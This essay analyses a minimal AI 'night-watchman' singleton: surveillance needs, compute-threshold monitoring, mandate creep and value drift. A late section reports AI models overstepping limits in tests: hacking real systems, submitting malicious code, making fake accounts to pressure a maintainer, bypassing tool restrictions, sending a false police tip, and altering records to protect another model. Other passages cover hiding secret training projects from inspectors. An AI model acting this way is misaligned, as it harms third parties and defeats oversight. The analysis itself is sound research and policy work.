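A regime that bans only one kind of act may still have to watch everybody. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom explains why by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Nearly all the balls so far have been white, for beneficial inventions, or some shade of grey, for mixed or moderately harmful ones. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

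Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found an easy way to set off a nuclear explosion, by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A government could close the physics departments, but students would wonder why, and some would guess correctly. It could ban glass, but broken panes would still be around for decades. Real atomic bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and Bostrom thinks humanity was simply lucky that both are very hard to make.

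Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis says that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves what he calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing crimes, and the world cannot reliably solve its global coordination problems. People also have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilization even if they suffered badly for it. Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts for over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

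The threat of punishment is not enough to prevent attacks with a weapon that anyone could make at home, because some people don't care about being punished. Bostrom finds it plausible that this is true of more than one person in a million, which would be over 8,200 people today. The police would therefore need to monitor everyone closely enough to intercept anybody who started to prepare an attack, which he calls *preventive policing*.

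A post on the EA Forum, *on the vulnerable world hypothesis*, objects that not many people want to cause global catastrophes. This seems true, but Bostrom's argument does not require many. If only one person in a billion wanted to, there would be about eight such people. They might well end civilization if each could start a pandemic that killed billions, though if each could only destroy a city, the damage would be terrible but civilization would survive.

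### From the Panopticon to a list of suspects

Bostrom illustrates really intensive surveillance with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones, which he deliberately gives the Orwellian name "freedom tag". AI programs interpret the video and sound as they arrive and pass anything that looks suspicious to a human officer, who can ask the wearer for an explanation or send a drone to take a closer look. The system blurs intimate body parts, and other programs and people monitor the officers.

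He estimates that if this cost about $140 a year per person, the world could monitor everyone for less than 1 percent of its output. For 8.2 billion people, the total would be about $1.15 trillion a year. He adds that the system might save money, because it would also prevent most ordinary crime.

A full-time watcher at the 2022 price would cost more than 600 times as much as Bostrom's tag. The price of computing would have to keep falling for about 11 years at the fastest historical rate, or 36 years at the slowest, to close the gap. The tag is cheaper mainly because simple programs sort through nearly all the footage and pass only a small part to an officer with human judgement, instead of a whole mind watching each person. This works if the programs can recognize what they are looking for. Footage of a plotter doing something that didn't resemble any weapon the programs had encountered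 might never reach an officer.

In a note, Bostrom mentions a cheaper version in which only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" would have to wear tags. A list of one person in 10,000 would have 820,000 names. If 8,200 people in the world would use a weapon of mass destruction, a random list would include fewer than one of them on average. A perfect list would include all 8,200, along with 99 harmless people for each dangerous one. A list that found 99 percent of them would still miss 82. To make a good list, the regime would need to know something about everybody's habits, purchases and beliefs. It would therefore have to pay for some cheaper kind of surveillance of everyone, in addition to the $72 billion a year for watching one person in 10,000.

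A regime would need much less surveillance if the dangerous technology required a rare ingredient. It can control nuclear weapons largely by tracking plutonium and uranium. Bostrom suggests creating a similar bottleneck in biology. Governments could require laboratories to order DNA from a few closely monitored companies instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. He warns that such measures protect only against particular dangers and might stop working.

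Bostrom's argument favours a narrow mandate with enormous capacity. It supports giving governments the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, and some global body the power to settle disputes that could devastate civilization. That body would not need the power to make states cooperate on anything else. He suggests building the surveillance system in advance and leaving most of it unused, because there might be only hours or days of warning before an attack. He accepts that people could take control of such a system and use it for other purposes.

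A regime with the Panopticon would also have less to fear from encryption, which Bostrom elsewhere counts as an obstacle to strongly centralized singletons. If cameras can capture what people type and what appears on their screens, the regime can read their messages without breaking the encryption.

### How to find a rival AI

Every singleton has to prevent rival superintelligences, so how much even the narrowest regime must observe depends largely on how easy a rival is to hide. Companies have trained the most capable models on tens of thousands of scarce, specialized chips in buildings that use as much electricity as a town, and an inspector can find such a building. Regulators measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single steps of arithmetic, and one common threshold is 10^26 FLOPs.

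The weakness of this approach is that developers keep learning to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured how fast. They first put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 different tests. They then described a model's capability *C* as

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*,

where *F* is the number of operations used in training, *k* is how much extra operations help and *b* is the quality of the methods. They estimated *k* from three families of Llama models, made by Meta, because the models in each family had the same training recipe and differed mainly in size. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year. The number of operations needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

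This figure is very uncertain. The three families gave such different values of *k* that the yearly factor could be anywhere from 1 (no progress) to 50. Ho and colleagues also assumed that better methods save the same proportion of operations in small training runs as in large ones, but they didn't have enough data to test this.

The next table shows what this could mean for an inspector. For a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today, it gives the number of machines a secret project would need to train an equally capable model in 100 days. Each machine has eight A100s doing 10^15 operations a second.

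| Years from now | No progress | 6-fold progress each year | 50-fold progress each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11,600 | 11,600 | 11,600 |
| 1 | 11,600 | 1,900 | 230 |
| 2 | 11,600 | 320 | 5 |
| 3 | 11,600 | 54 | 1 |
| 5 | 11,600 | 2 | 1 |

In the middle column, the project shrinks within five years from a large data centre to something that would fit in a cupboard. Progress might slow well before then, and a capable model may need more memory than two machines have. But the table assumes chips from 2020, and a project with newer ones would need fewer machines.

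### The threshold problem

In December 2026 Anthropic published evidence that the problem had already begun. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, including some that set performance records. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) quoted Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as warning that a threshold of 10^26 could miss capable models. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. If the number of operations needed falls 6-fold each year, a threshold ten times lower delays the problem by about 15 months.

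An inspector could measure something closer to capability instead. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns skills such as solving scientific problems and writing code. Radar Digital gives examples from the company's data. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149.

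Anthropic therefore proposes combining several measurements, including what finished models can do, whether they can escape monitoring and how much AI contributes to building its successors. Independent evaluators would have access to the laboratories' internal processes. This would give a regime a much better idea of what a laboratory had built than counting its chips would. But evaluators can test only the models they know about, so they would still need another way to find a secret laboratory.

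The news worried some people who had hoped to slow AI by treaty. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called it really bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on monitoring chips. One of these, Plan A, would make new training methods public, on the assumption that inspectors were watching every group of chips large enough to use them. Another forum member concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan A's designers had assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

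Vladimir Nesov, who writes often about the economics of AI training, replied that the answer depends on how many operations the more dangerous capabilities require. He added that Anthropic's statement covered most of its models, not all, and that the strongest ones had probably used more operations. If a model like Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, and newer methods need a third as many, a secret project would still need 10^26. This correction is fair, but if Ho's central estimate is right, a factor of three delays the problem by only about seven months.

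Even a limit on known companies requires close observation. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose slowing AI by reducing the share of computing power that companies spend on making models more capable, in one example from 66 percent to 20 percent. Each company would have to keep a database that recorded the type of work, user, chips, hours, model and data for every computing job. Dean and Larsen admit that this basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but think additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent.

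An error of 6 percent might be good enough for a treaty meant to slow an industry down, since a treaty can tolerate some cheating as long as nobody gains too much from it. It is much too large for a singleton, which might lose its position because of a single project it failed to find. If a company with Anthropic's spending could hide 6 percent of its computing, it would have about $2.4 billion a year for secret work. At the 2022 price, that would rent about 27,000 eight-chip machines all year, more than twice as many as the first row of the table requires.

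A singleton would have an easier job than treaty inspectors. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) surveys ways for two rival powers to check on each other, when either can refuse to let the other's inspectors in. A singleton could enter any building and control the factories that make the chips, but it would still have to deal with the chips that people already own.

A small secret project would also be heavily outnumbered. If the estimate in *AGI and Lock-in* is right, one eight-chip machine can run roughly one human-level AI, so a project with 54 machines would have about 54 workers against the regime's billions. It could not win an ordinary war or outgrow the regime quickly, so it would have to build an AI much more intelligent than the regime's, design a weapon that a few people could use against everyone, or break into the regime's computers. The regime could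 reduce the first danger by continuing to improve its own AI, because a model that was ahead today would be behind in a few years. That would not help against the second, since better AI would not make an engineered virus less deadly to people.

### When the secret is an idea

If training a dangerous model comes to require only a few chips, knowledge of how to do it will replace chips as the scarce ingredient. A regime that wanted to control such training could watch every computer in the world or try to stop the knowledge from spreading.

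Finnveden and colleagues think a regime would probably not need to censor political or religious arguments, since loyal machines would not be moved by them. But a training method can be dangerous without anyone believing in it, and one person who understands it may be enough to make it so. A regime with no interest in anyone's opinions could therefore still end up reading research papers, restricting what universities teach and listening to conversations between engineers.

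Censorship might not work for long either, and Bostrom considers it a stopgap at best. In his story about glass and metal, the scientist who discovers the secret cannot persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret further. Other people can also discover it for themselves.

The alternative, watching every computer, leaves people free to learn but takes away their privacy. Under both options, the regime prohibits very few things. As long as a dangerous AI needed thousands of chips, a regime that controlled only chips might be almost as unobtrusive as Bostrom's nearly invisible superintelligence. Ten years later, the same regime might have to look inside every home computer to enforce the same mandate. A singleton's scope can therefore stay fixed while the capacity it needs grows enormously.

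The regime would not necessarily have to observe more every year. Its lead might become so large that no AI built on a home computer could hurt it, or better defences might make engineered pathogens harmless. Bostrom describes vulnerabilities as periods that can end when protective technology becomes affordable. But the regime could not know in advance which of these changes would come first, so it would have a reason to build more capacity than it needed at the time.

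### Attacks on the regime's own computers

Finnveden and colleagues' main uncertainty about military threats is cybersecurity. They wonder whether sufficiently centralized power would let a hack cause worldwide problems that it would not cause in a more decentralized world.

The institution's general defence against destruction is to keep many copies of everything, which works much better against bombs than against hackers. Suppose it has 1,000 sites and each has a 10 percent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing every site is 1 in 10^1000. If all the sites run the same software and the danger is a flaw in that software, the chance of losing them all is 10 percent, however many there are. The institution could use different software at different sites, but it would then have to check the loyalty of several kinds of machine instead of one.

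Hacking is also easier to prepare in secret than most other kinds of attack. An army needs factories and a pathogen needs a laboratory, but an intruder may need only a computer and a connection. The regime's own surveillance could make it more vulnerable. If everyone wore one of Bostrom's tags, somebody who broke into the network could see what the police saw, or perhaps show them false pictures.

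The worry became more serious in December 2026, when Radar Digital reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had used AI to discover flaws in the encryption that protects the internet. A worldwide regime would rely on encryption to keep its messages secret, and on closely related methods to prove that its orders were genuine. An enemy who could forge those orders would not have to defeat the machines loyal to the regime, because they would obey the forgeries.

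A dominant institution could look for such flaws too. It would own most of the world's AI and could set millions of machines to search its own software for mistakes. The discovery therefore supports both sides of the argument to some extent. It shows that AI can find weaknesses in systems that almost everyone relies on, but whoever has more and better AI will usually find them first. That may not be enough for a regime that hopes to last for millions of years, because its opponents could still occasionally find a flaw before it does.

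Intrusion is probably a greater danger for a maximal singleton. If one system runs hospitals, payrolls, courts and power stations, an intruder has many ways in and can shut down all these services at once. Under a minimal singleton, national governments and private companies would run their own systems, so society could keep working while the regime recovered. The regime would be less secure than society, because even a minimal singleton would have weapons and surveillance under a single command.

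A dominant regime could keep some of its forces disconnected from every network, with older software and their own sealed instructions, so that they could rebuild the rest after an attack. These reserves would react slowly, and they would have to decide for themselves whether their orders came from the regime or from someone who had broken into it.

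## Whether a narrow mandate can stay narrow

A regime able to search every computer for dangerous AI could also enforce almost any other law. Whether it stays minimal depends on its instructions and on who can change them. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* sets out such instructions in some detail, and several go beyond stopping invasions, bioterror and rival superintelligences.

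### Claims to space

The watchman would stop countries from claiming large parts of space too early. The researcher who proposed it imagines a 1700 treaty in which England gave the other major powers Canada in exchange for the Milky Way outside the Earth. Nobody today should honour such a treaty, because the powers of 1700 did not speak for later generations and had no idea how much they were giving away. For the same reasons, the watchman should stop Singapore's probes if Singapore bought a large part of the reachable universe and sent them out to settle it.

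Keeping the peace requires some control over probes, since two countries might fight over a star, and distant colonists might build a rival to the watchman. But the watchman could deal with both dangers by inspecting the probes and sending a guard with them, as Forethought proposes. The researcher's reasons are consent and fairness to future people, which would apply even if every government on Earth peacefully accepted Singapore's claim. The duty is therefore a political judgement, and it leads to another, because somebody must decide when people have become wise enough to start claiming stars. The researcher has no worked-out plan for making that decision.

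One reader thought the duty unnecessary because other countries would ignore an absurd claim. When Spain and Portugal divided the lands beyond Europe between them in the Treaty of Tordesillas in 1494, the rest of the world took almost no notice. But England and France could ignore the treaty because they had armed ships. An absurd claim becomes harder to ignore if a watchman forbids war and protects existing property, so the watchman needs some rule about which claims it will protect. The least ambitious rule would be to protect no claim to a place that nobody has reached.

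### Lock-in and authoritarian rule

The watchman is also supposed to prevent other kinds of lock-in, such as authoritarian rule that AI enforces permanently. But a dictatorship that attacks nobody has not broken the peace. To stop it, the watchman would have to intervene in a country's domestic government, which a minimal singleton leaves alone.

A watchman with a duty to prevent lock-in would also have to decide which permanent arrangements are bad. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish its basic principles of democracy and human dignity. This is a deliberate attempt at lock-in, and many people admire it. A watchman that opposed all lock-in would have to oppose this clause. To oppose only bad lock-in, it would need a theory of good government, and China would hardly sign a treaty that classed its own system as bad. If the duty covered only attempts by one country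 to impose permanent rule on another, it would add nothing to the ban on aggression.

### Extortion

Finally, the watchman would forbid underhanded tactics in negotiations. In the researcher's example, the United States should not be able to threaten to draw pictures of Muhammad unless Muslim countries sign a deal. This has some connection with peace, since threats can escalate, and countries that can no longer threaten war may look for other threats. But one reader objected that most negotiating tactics are underhanded in some sense, because they use whatever leverage one side has over the other.

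Nozick's discussion of blackmail suggests that a deal is, roughly, extortion if one party gets nothing from it except relief from a harm, and would have been better off if the other party had never had anything to do with them. By this test, the threat to draw pictures counts as extortion. A threat to stop buying a country's oil does not, because the country would be worse off if the Americans had never been customers.

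Other cases would be harder. Suppose a country threatens to dam a river unless its downstream neighbour pays. The payment is compensation for giving up something useful if the country wants the dam for electricity, but it is extortion if the country would never have considered a dam except to demand money. To tell the difference, the watchman would need to know the parties' real motives in every important negotiation in the world.

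The reader who objected to these duties thought they made the plan incoherent, because a superintelligence shouldn't also have to settle international conflicts if extinction is a real danger, and should have much more ambitious values if it isn't. The reader overlooked the possibility that a war between great powers could itself cause extinction. The objection works better against the rules on extortion and space, which make agreement harder without doing much for survival. The reader who had developed the Guardian AI idea would narrow the mandate further, to stopping rival AIs and "self-replicating weapons", such as engineered germs, and thought general peacekeeping was much thornier.

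### Dangers the mandate misses

The mandate may also grow to cover dangers it left out, such as propaganda. To stop propaganda, the watchman would have to judge political speech everywhere, and the reader who raised this danger warned that a slightly wrong rule might lock in a bad result. Requiring AI systems to disclose who runs them would take less judgement than banning manipulation, but it would still regulate speech, and a persuasive campaign could comply with it.

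Gradual loss of human influence is even further from a watchman's normal work. Governments that no longer needed human workers, taxpayers or soldiers would have less reason to care what people wanted. *Gradual Disempowerment* examines how incentives like these change as machines replace people. People could lose influence this way without an attack, a weapon or a broken treaty, so the watchman would have nothing to stop. To prevent the loss, it might have to reserve jobs, property or political offices for people, and it would then be governing economies. If it did not, people could lose control of the countries it protected even while it performed all its duties.

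How much a country loses from a ban on war depends on what happens instead when talks fail. In a simple bargaining model that goes back to the mathematician John Nash, each side gets what it would have had without a deal, plus half of whatever the deal adds. Suppose countries A and B both want an asteroid worth 100 points. A would have a 70 percent chance of winning a war over it, and each side would lose 10 points by fighting. Without a deal, A can expect 60 points and B 20. A deal saves the 20 points they would have lost by fighting, so A gets 70 and B gets 30. The table compares this with three rules a watchman might enforce instead.

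| If talks fail | A without a deal | B without a deal | Likely deal (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The countries go to war | 60 | 20 | 70, 30 |
| Nobody may use the asteroid | 0 | 0 | 50, 50 |
| A court divides it by population, and B has 80 percent of the people | 20 | 80 | 20, 80 |
| The first to arrive keeps it, and B has faster ships | 0 | 100 | 0, 100 |

A loses between 20 and 70 points by accepting the watchman, depending on a rule that has nothing to do with stopping armies. Having no rule would not avoid the problem, because the watchman would then in effect protect whoever got there first. So even keeping the peace, the watchman's core duty, requires a political judgement.

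### How a mandate grows

Even if the founders left out the rules on space and extortion, the watchman's work could still expand. The simplest way is *reinterpretation*, in which the words of the mandate stay the same but come to cover more. One reader pointed out that it is unclear whether "invasion" would include China sending police officers to Taiwan to arrest people. The same reader asked what the watchman would do if a state began killing a regional minority and the minority tried to secede. Under the proposal, the watchman must prevent genocide, but saving the minority might mean creating a new country.

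Human institutions have expanded in this way for good reasons. The United Nations Charter gives the Security Council primary responsibility for international peace and security. In September 2014 the council declared the Ebola outbreak in Africa a threat to both, although no country was attacking another. Few people objected, because the outbreak was terrible and more help was welcome. A watchman's mandate would probably grow through similar cases, in which refusing to act would look heartless.

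A regime can also *derive new duties from self-protection*. The watchman must prevent anything that would stop it from protecting the world. That may require controlling computer chips, then research on training methods, and then subjects whose wealth is growing faster than its own. It might also regard a popular movement to abolish it as a danger, and each of these steps could be a correct inference from the one before.

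The founders could try to limit this by telling the watchman to weigh the benefits of a restriction against its costs. But suppose it treats losing power as being as bad as a billion deaths, and a ban on some branch of research as being as bad as 1,000. It will impose the ban if the research raises its risk of losing power by more than one in a million. Almost any powerful technology might raise the risk that much, and nobody could measure such a small risk well enough to prove the watchman wrong.

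The last way is *capture*, in which someone with wider aims takes over the regime's weapons and surveillance. A coup is the obvious example, but capture can also be lawful. One reader of the proposal suggested an inspection force that could search anywhere, on condition that it enforced only a ban on self-replicating weapons. Human inspectors would remember whatever else they saw, but AI inspectors could have their memories wiped so that only a report on weapons survived. Another reader replied that people would have no reason to believe such a promise, and that even if it was kept at first, governments would be tempted to use the precedent for other searches. Wiping memories would stop inspectors from revealing what else they saw, but a government could still change what they must report.

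### Whether a machine would want more power

Human officials often try to enlarge their departments because they enjoy status, want higher salaries or fear losing their jobs. Bostrom and Goertzel are probably right that a machine need not share these motives. But a mandate can expand without them, and capture doesn't depend on the machine's motives at all. The Security Council did not need vanity to take up Ebola, and a watchman that banned a branch of research to protect itself would be doing what its founders asked. A perfectly loyal machine might even expand its work more consistently than a human official, who would get tired, feel embarrassed or stop for the day.

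Nozick offers a moral reason for a state to stop at protecting rights. Each person has only one life, he argues, and nobody may use one person as a resource for others without that person's consent. He considers taxing earnings to be on a par with forced labour. In one example, a million basketball fans each pay 25 cents extra to watch Wilt Chamberlain, who ends the season $250,000 richer. If the original distribution of money was fair and everyone paid willingly, it is hard to see who has a complaint. A state that wanted to preserve that distribution would have to keep forbidding such payments or taking the money back.

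Many philosophers reject this argument. They reply, for example, that the state partly creates property rights, or that Chamberlain's wealth could give him unfair power over people who never bought a ticket. The argument also covers only what a state may do, and most states have ignored it.

Nozick's argument is more useful for how it treats rights, as *side constraints* that limit what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal. He contrasts this with a goal of minimizing total rights violations, which could require the state to violate one person's rights to protect several others. A watchman with the goal of maximizing peace would have the same reason to violate rights, as the calculation about banning research shows. If its instructions instead forbade it to punish peaceful speech or search a home without evidence, no estimate of the danger would justify an exception.

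Such constraints could stop a watchman from preventing the disasters people want it to prevent. If anyone can build a plague at home, a watchman that may not search without evidence might fail to find one in time. Nozick deliberately left open whether a state may violate side constraints to avoid what he called "catastrophic moral horror". A minimal singleton exists mainly to prevent such catastrophes, so it would often face the question he left open.

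### Safeguards

The main safeguard is the specification, which the major powers would agree on in advance. It would give everyone a text to cite when the watchman does something new, but it would settle only the disputes that the founders could foresee. One reader argued that no set of simple and unambiguous rules could cover international politics without loopholes. If the specification includes a duty of self-protection, the watchman could expand its control to protect itself without violating it.

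For unclear cases, the researcher suggests a panel of people, AIs or people with AI help, which would interpret the rules as a court interprets statutes. Its members could decide that an epidemic is not a breach of the peace or, like the Security Council, that it is one, so whoever appoints them would gain a lawful way to change the mandate.

Alternatively, the watchman could simulate a panel and follow what it predicts the members would agree on. This would be quick, and nobody could bribe the members. But the panel wouldn't be an independent check on the watchman, because a mistaken idea of what people want would distort its prediction too. Real people could check a sample of the rulings, but even if they checked 100 and agreed with every one, the simulation could still be wrong in about 3 percent of cases. The most dangerous mistakes would probably come in new situations that the sample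 didn't include.

The researcher also suggests resolving ambiguities by working out a fair bargain among the world powers, in proportion to their power, but says that this would need a better specification. One difficulty is deciding what counts as power once the watchman has made armies much less useful. If it still counted armies, countries would have a reason to keep building weapons they could never use, just to have more influence over its rules. Counting wealth instead would give rich countries more influence.

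The founders would also make the mandate hard to amend. Only a consensus of the major powers could change the watchman's duties or retire it, which would prevent any one government from openly widening the mandate. But the major powers could agree to widen it in ways that harm small countries, which would have no veto. A century later, somebody would also have to decide which powers count as major, since the researcher does not want the rules to name countries.

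A bigger problem is that the consensus rule applies to amendments but not to interpretations. A panel could extend the mandate to epidemics by a single ruling, but reversing that ruling by amendment would take the agreement of every major power. Any power that had benefited could refuse, leaving the wider mandate in place. The founders could reduce this danger by making new interpretations expire after a few years unless the major powers renewed them, though expiry would not undo anything the watchman had already destroyed or locked in.

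The remaining safeguard is to have separate systems choose an action, check that it is within the mandate and carry it out. This would make it harder for one faulty or captured system to act alone, but it would help less if the systems shared a misunderstanding of the mandate. The US Constitution also separates powers, but in 1942 the Supreme Court, which was supposed to check Congress, let Congress expand its power to regulate commerce between the states. The case concerned Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer who had grown more wheat than a federal quota allowed, largely for use on his own farm. The court ruled unanimously that Congress could regulate this wheat because farmers who grow their own buy less of it, and together they can affect the national market.

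In his discussion of the AI Nanny, Goertzel suggests getting a feel for how such a system behaves before giving it too much power. A watchman could begin by issuing warnings while national armies could still overrule it. But a trial would show only how it behaved while others could still stop it, and difficult questions about how to interpret its mandate might not come up for decades.

### How present AI systems treat their limits

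AI systems already sometimes go beyond the narrow tasks that companies give them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

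A false belief about being in a simulation explains some of this behaviour, but it is a weaker excuse for what a model did in a test by the UK AI Security Institute. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left the model's internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organizations. For instance, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

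The institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. This did not make attacks less frequent, although the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. A system can therefore recognize that an action is harmful and still take it. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

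Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports other cases from a wider range of work. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link shorteners to get around limits in its own tool for fetching pages. Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world effects and were significantly less severe than the earlier incidents.

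These cases differ in how clear the limit was. Claude got around limits built into its fetching tool. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a case where the problem was closer to vague instructions. Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to invent example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and then perform them. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police, and the model sent them a false tip about an unsolved murder. Almost anyone would have understood that the task did not include this, even if nobody had thought to forbid it.

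Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the July cases and the institute's incident partly to poor operational security. It also names two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The second is particularly relevant to a minimal singleton, because a narrow task limits what a system is trying to achieve but not what it will do to achieve it. The models attacked strangers' computers while trying to finish a test, and none of them needed a desire for wider powers to do so.

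Other case studies from Anthropic raise doubts about separated powers. In some, models altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript, and the motives Anthropic describes include protecting another model. A system meant to check whether a watchman has exceeded its mandate would be much less useful if it were inclined to protect the watchman. Anthropic also reports substantial progress in reducing misaligned behaviour in its earlier blackmail tests, so developers can correct at least some of these tendencies once they have found them.

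These incidents don't show that a machine with a narrow mandate must exceed it. The most serious cases come from tests where developers had turned off the usual safeguards against hacking, and serious cases seem to be rare elsewhere. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found nothing as severe beyond the four cases it already knew about. An earlier, smaller search had missed one of those four. A future superintelligence might also understand its founders' intentions far better than Haiku 4.5 understood its task.

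They are still more relevant than they first appear, because a watchman could not have safeguards that stopped it from breaking into computers or disabling weapons, since its job would require both. It would also make a great many decisions. If it considered using force 1,000 times a day and exceeded its mandate once in a million decisions, it would do so about once every three years, and each case could become a precedent. After the October cases, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A watchman has instructions to resist being shut down except by agreed procedures, so its founders could take a similar precaution only if they had written it into those procedures before switching it on.

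## Whether a regime can keep its aims and agents fixed

Most governments change their aims within a few generations, even if nobody overthrows them. A regime run by AI might keep its aims much longer. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that people with AGI could store a detailed description of almost any set of values and build institutions that faithfully pursued those values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. This claim leaves open whether anyone would want to do so.

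The dominant institution could put down any revolt because its machines would do all the essential work, but this would not protect it if the machines' own goals changed. An unintended change of this kind, called *value drift*, could eventually lead a regime to pursue something its founders would have hated, even if it had defeated every enemy.

### Why human regimes end

Finnveden and colleagues attribute the instability of past governments to foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technology and rebellion. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before other countries destroyed it. The Aztec empire was about a century old when Spanish invaders and their local allies conquered it. Outsiders can also change a state without invading. Japan almost entirely gave up guns during its long isolation, and took them up again after an American fleet appeared in 1853. A singleton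 would face no such outside powers unless it encountered an alien civilisation.

Neighbours can also make rulers doubt themselves. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that this happened in the Soviet Union and in Mao's China. People in freer countries were obviously richer and happier, and senior officials were the most likely to see this for themselves. A regime could cut itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but it would then stop borrowing ideas from abroad and eventually fall so far behind that foreigners could remove it at little risk. A totalitarian world government would avoid both problems, because its officials would have nothing to compare it with and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone.

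Caplan thinks succession was the main weakness of Stalin's and Mao's regimes. Both men ruled until death. Nikita Khrushchev, who won the struggle to replace Stalin, kept the basic structure of the state but killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. His successors silenced public discussion of the party's crimes. As the leadership aged, however, it became harder to find a reliable veteran of the Stalin years, and in 1985 the party chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev. His moderate reforms escalated, and the Soviet Union fell apart in 1991. China changed faster. After Mao died in 1976, Deng Xiaoping won a brief power struggle, in effect returned farming to private hands and gradually moved towards a market economy, though China remained a dictatorship.

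Caplan argues that totalitarian rule ended in the Soviet Union and China because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain it, not because the systems had stopped working. He points out that both regimes were most secure when Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and that conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began. He finds it reasonable to believe that Stalin and Mao would still be in power if medicine had kept them in peak condition forever.

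An AI would not age, and future medicine might stop people from ageing too. But Finnveden and colleagues also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only 4 years longer without ageing. Most dictators face other dangers that are likely to remove them before old age does, so this finding need not contradict Caplan.

An example with invented numbers shows why the two findings are compatible. Suppose a dictator has a 10 percent chance each year of losing power to a coup, war or revolt, and a 3 percent chance of dying from the effects of ageing. The dictator will rule for about 8 years on average, or 10 without ageing. Now suppose loyal machines reduce the yearly risk of overthrow to 0.1 percent. The average becomes about 32 years with ageing and 1,000 without it. Ending ageing adds little to an insecure ruler's time in power, but it could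 greatly extend the rule of someone whom AI already protected from overthrow.

Inventions have also changed what people value. Farming brought people into larger groups, which favoured hierarchy and probably made people more willing to accept it. The printing press helped Protestantism to spread. Changes like these would stop at *technological maturity*, when a civilization has discovered every major technology. Finnveden and colleagues think inventions might stop having this effect sooner under a dominant institution. An invention can shift power to people with different values if the sides were fairly equal beforehand, but a regime with any number of loyal machines would start too far ahead. This argument is weaker for weapons that would let a few people attack everyone, since the attackers could use them even if they were far weaker than the regime.

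Rebellions can succeed because a regime's own supporters join them or stand aside, or because the rebels are strong enough to win anyway. Loyal machines would not change sides, and a stronger regime should be able to defeat everyone else. If the machines really are loyal, AI therefore removes two of the four causes fairly directly: ageing and desertion by supporters. It removes the other dangers only if the regime is already far stronger than everyone else.

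### Copies that outvote mistakes

Founders have usually had to leave their wishes in writing. Writing preserves words well, but nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a moral problem created by a new technology. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a regime could store whole minds instead. These might be uploads of the founders, or AIs that had discussed difficult cases with the founders at length and learned what the institution was for.

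A computer can keep such a mind unchanged by storing it more than once and correcting any copy that differs from the rest. The same method works for calculations. The regime divides a calculation into steps, runs each step on several machines and passes on the most common answer. If each machine independently makes a mistake with probability *p*, the chance that at least two out of three are wrong is

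3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³.

When *p* is 1 percent, this comes to about 0.03 percent. The middle column of the table shows how quickly the risk falls as the number of copies grows. In the last column, one case in 1,000 also contains something that misleads every copy in the same way.

| Copies | Chance of a wrong majority if all mistakes are independent | Chance if 1 case in 1,000 misleads every copy |
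|---|---|---|
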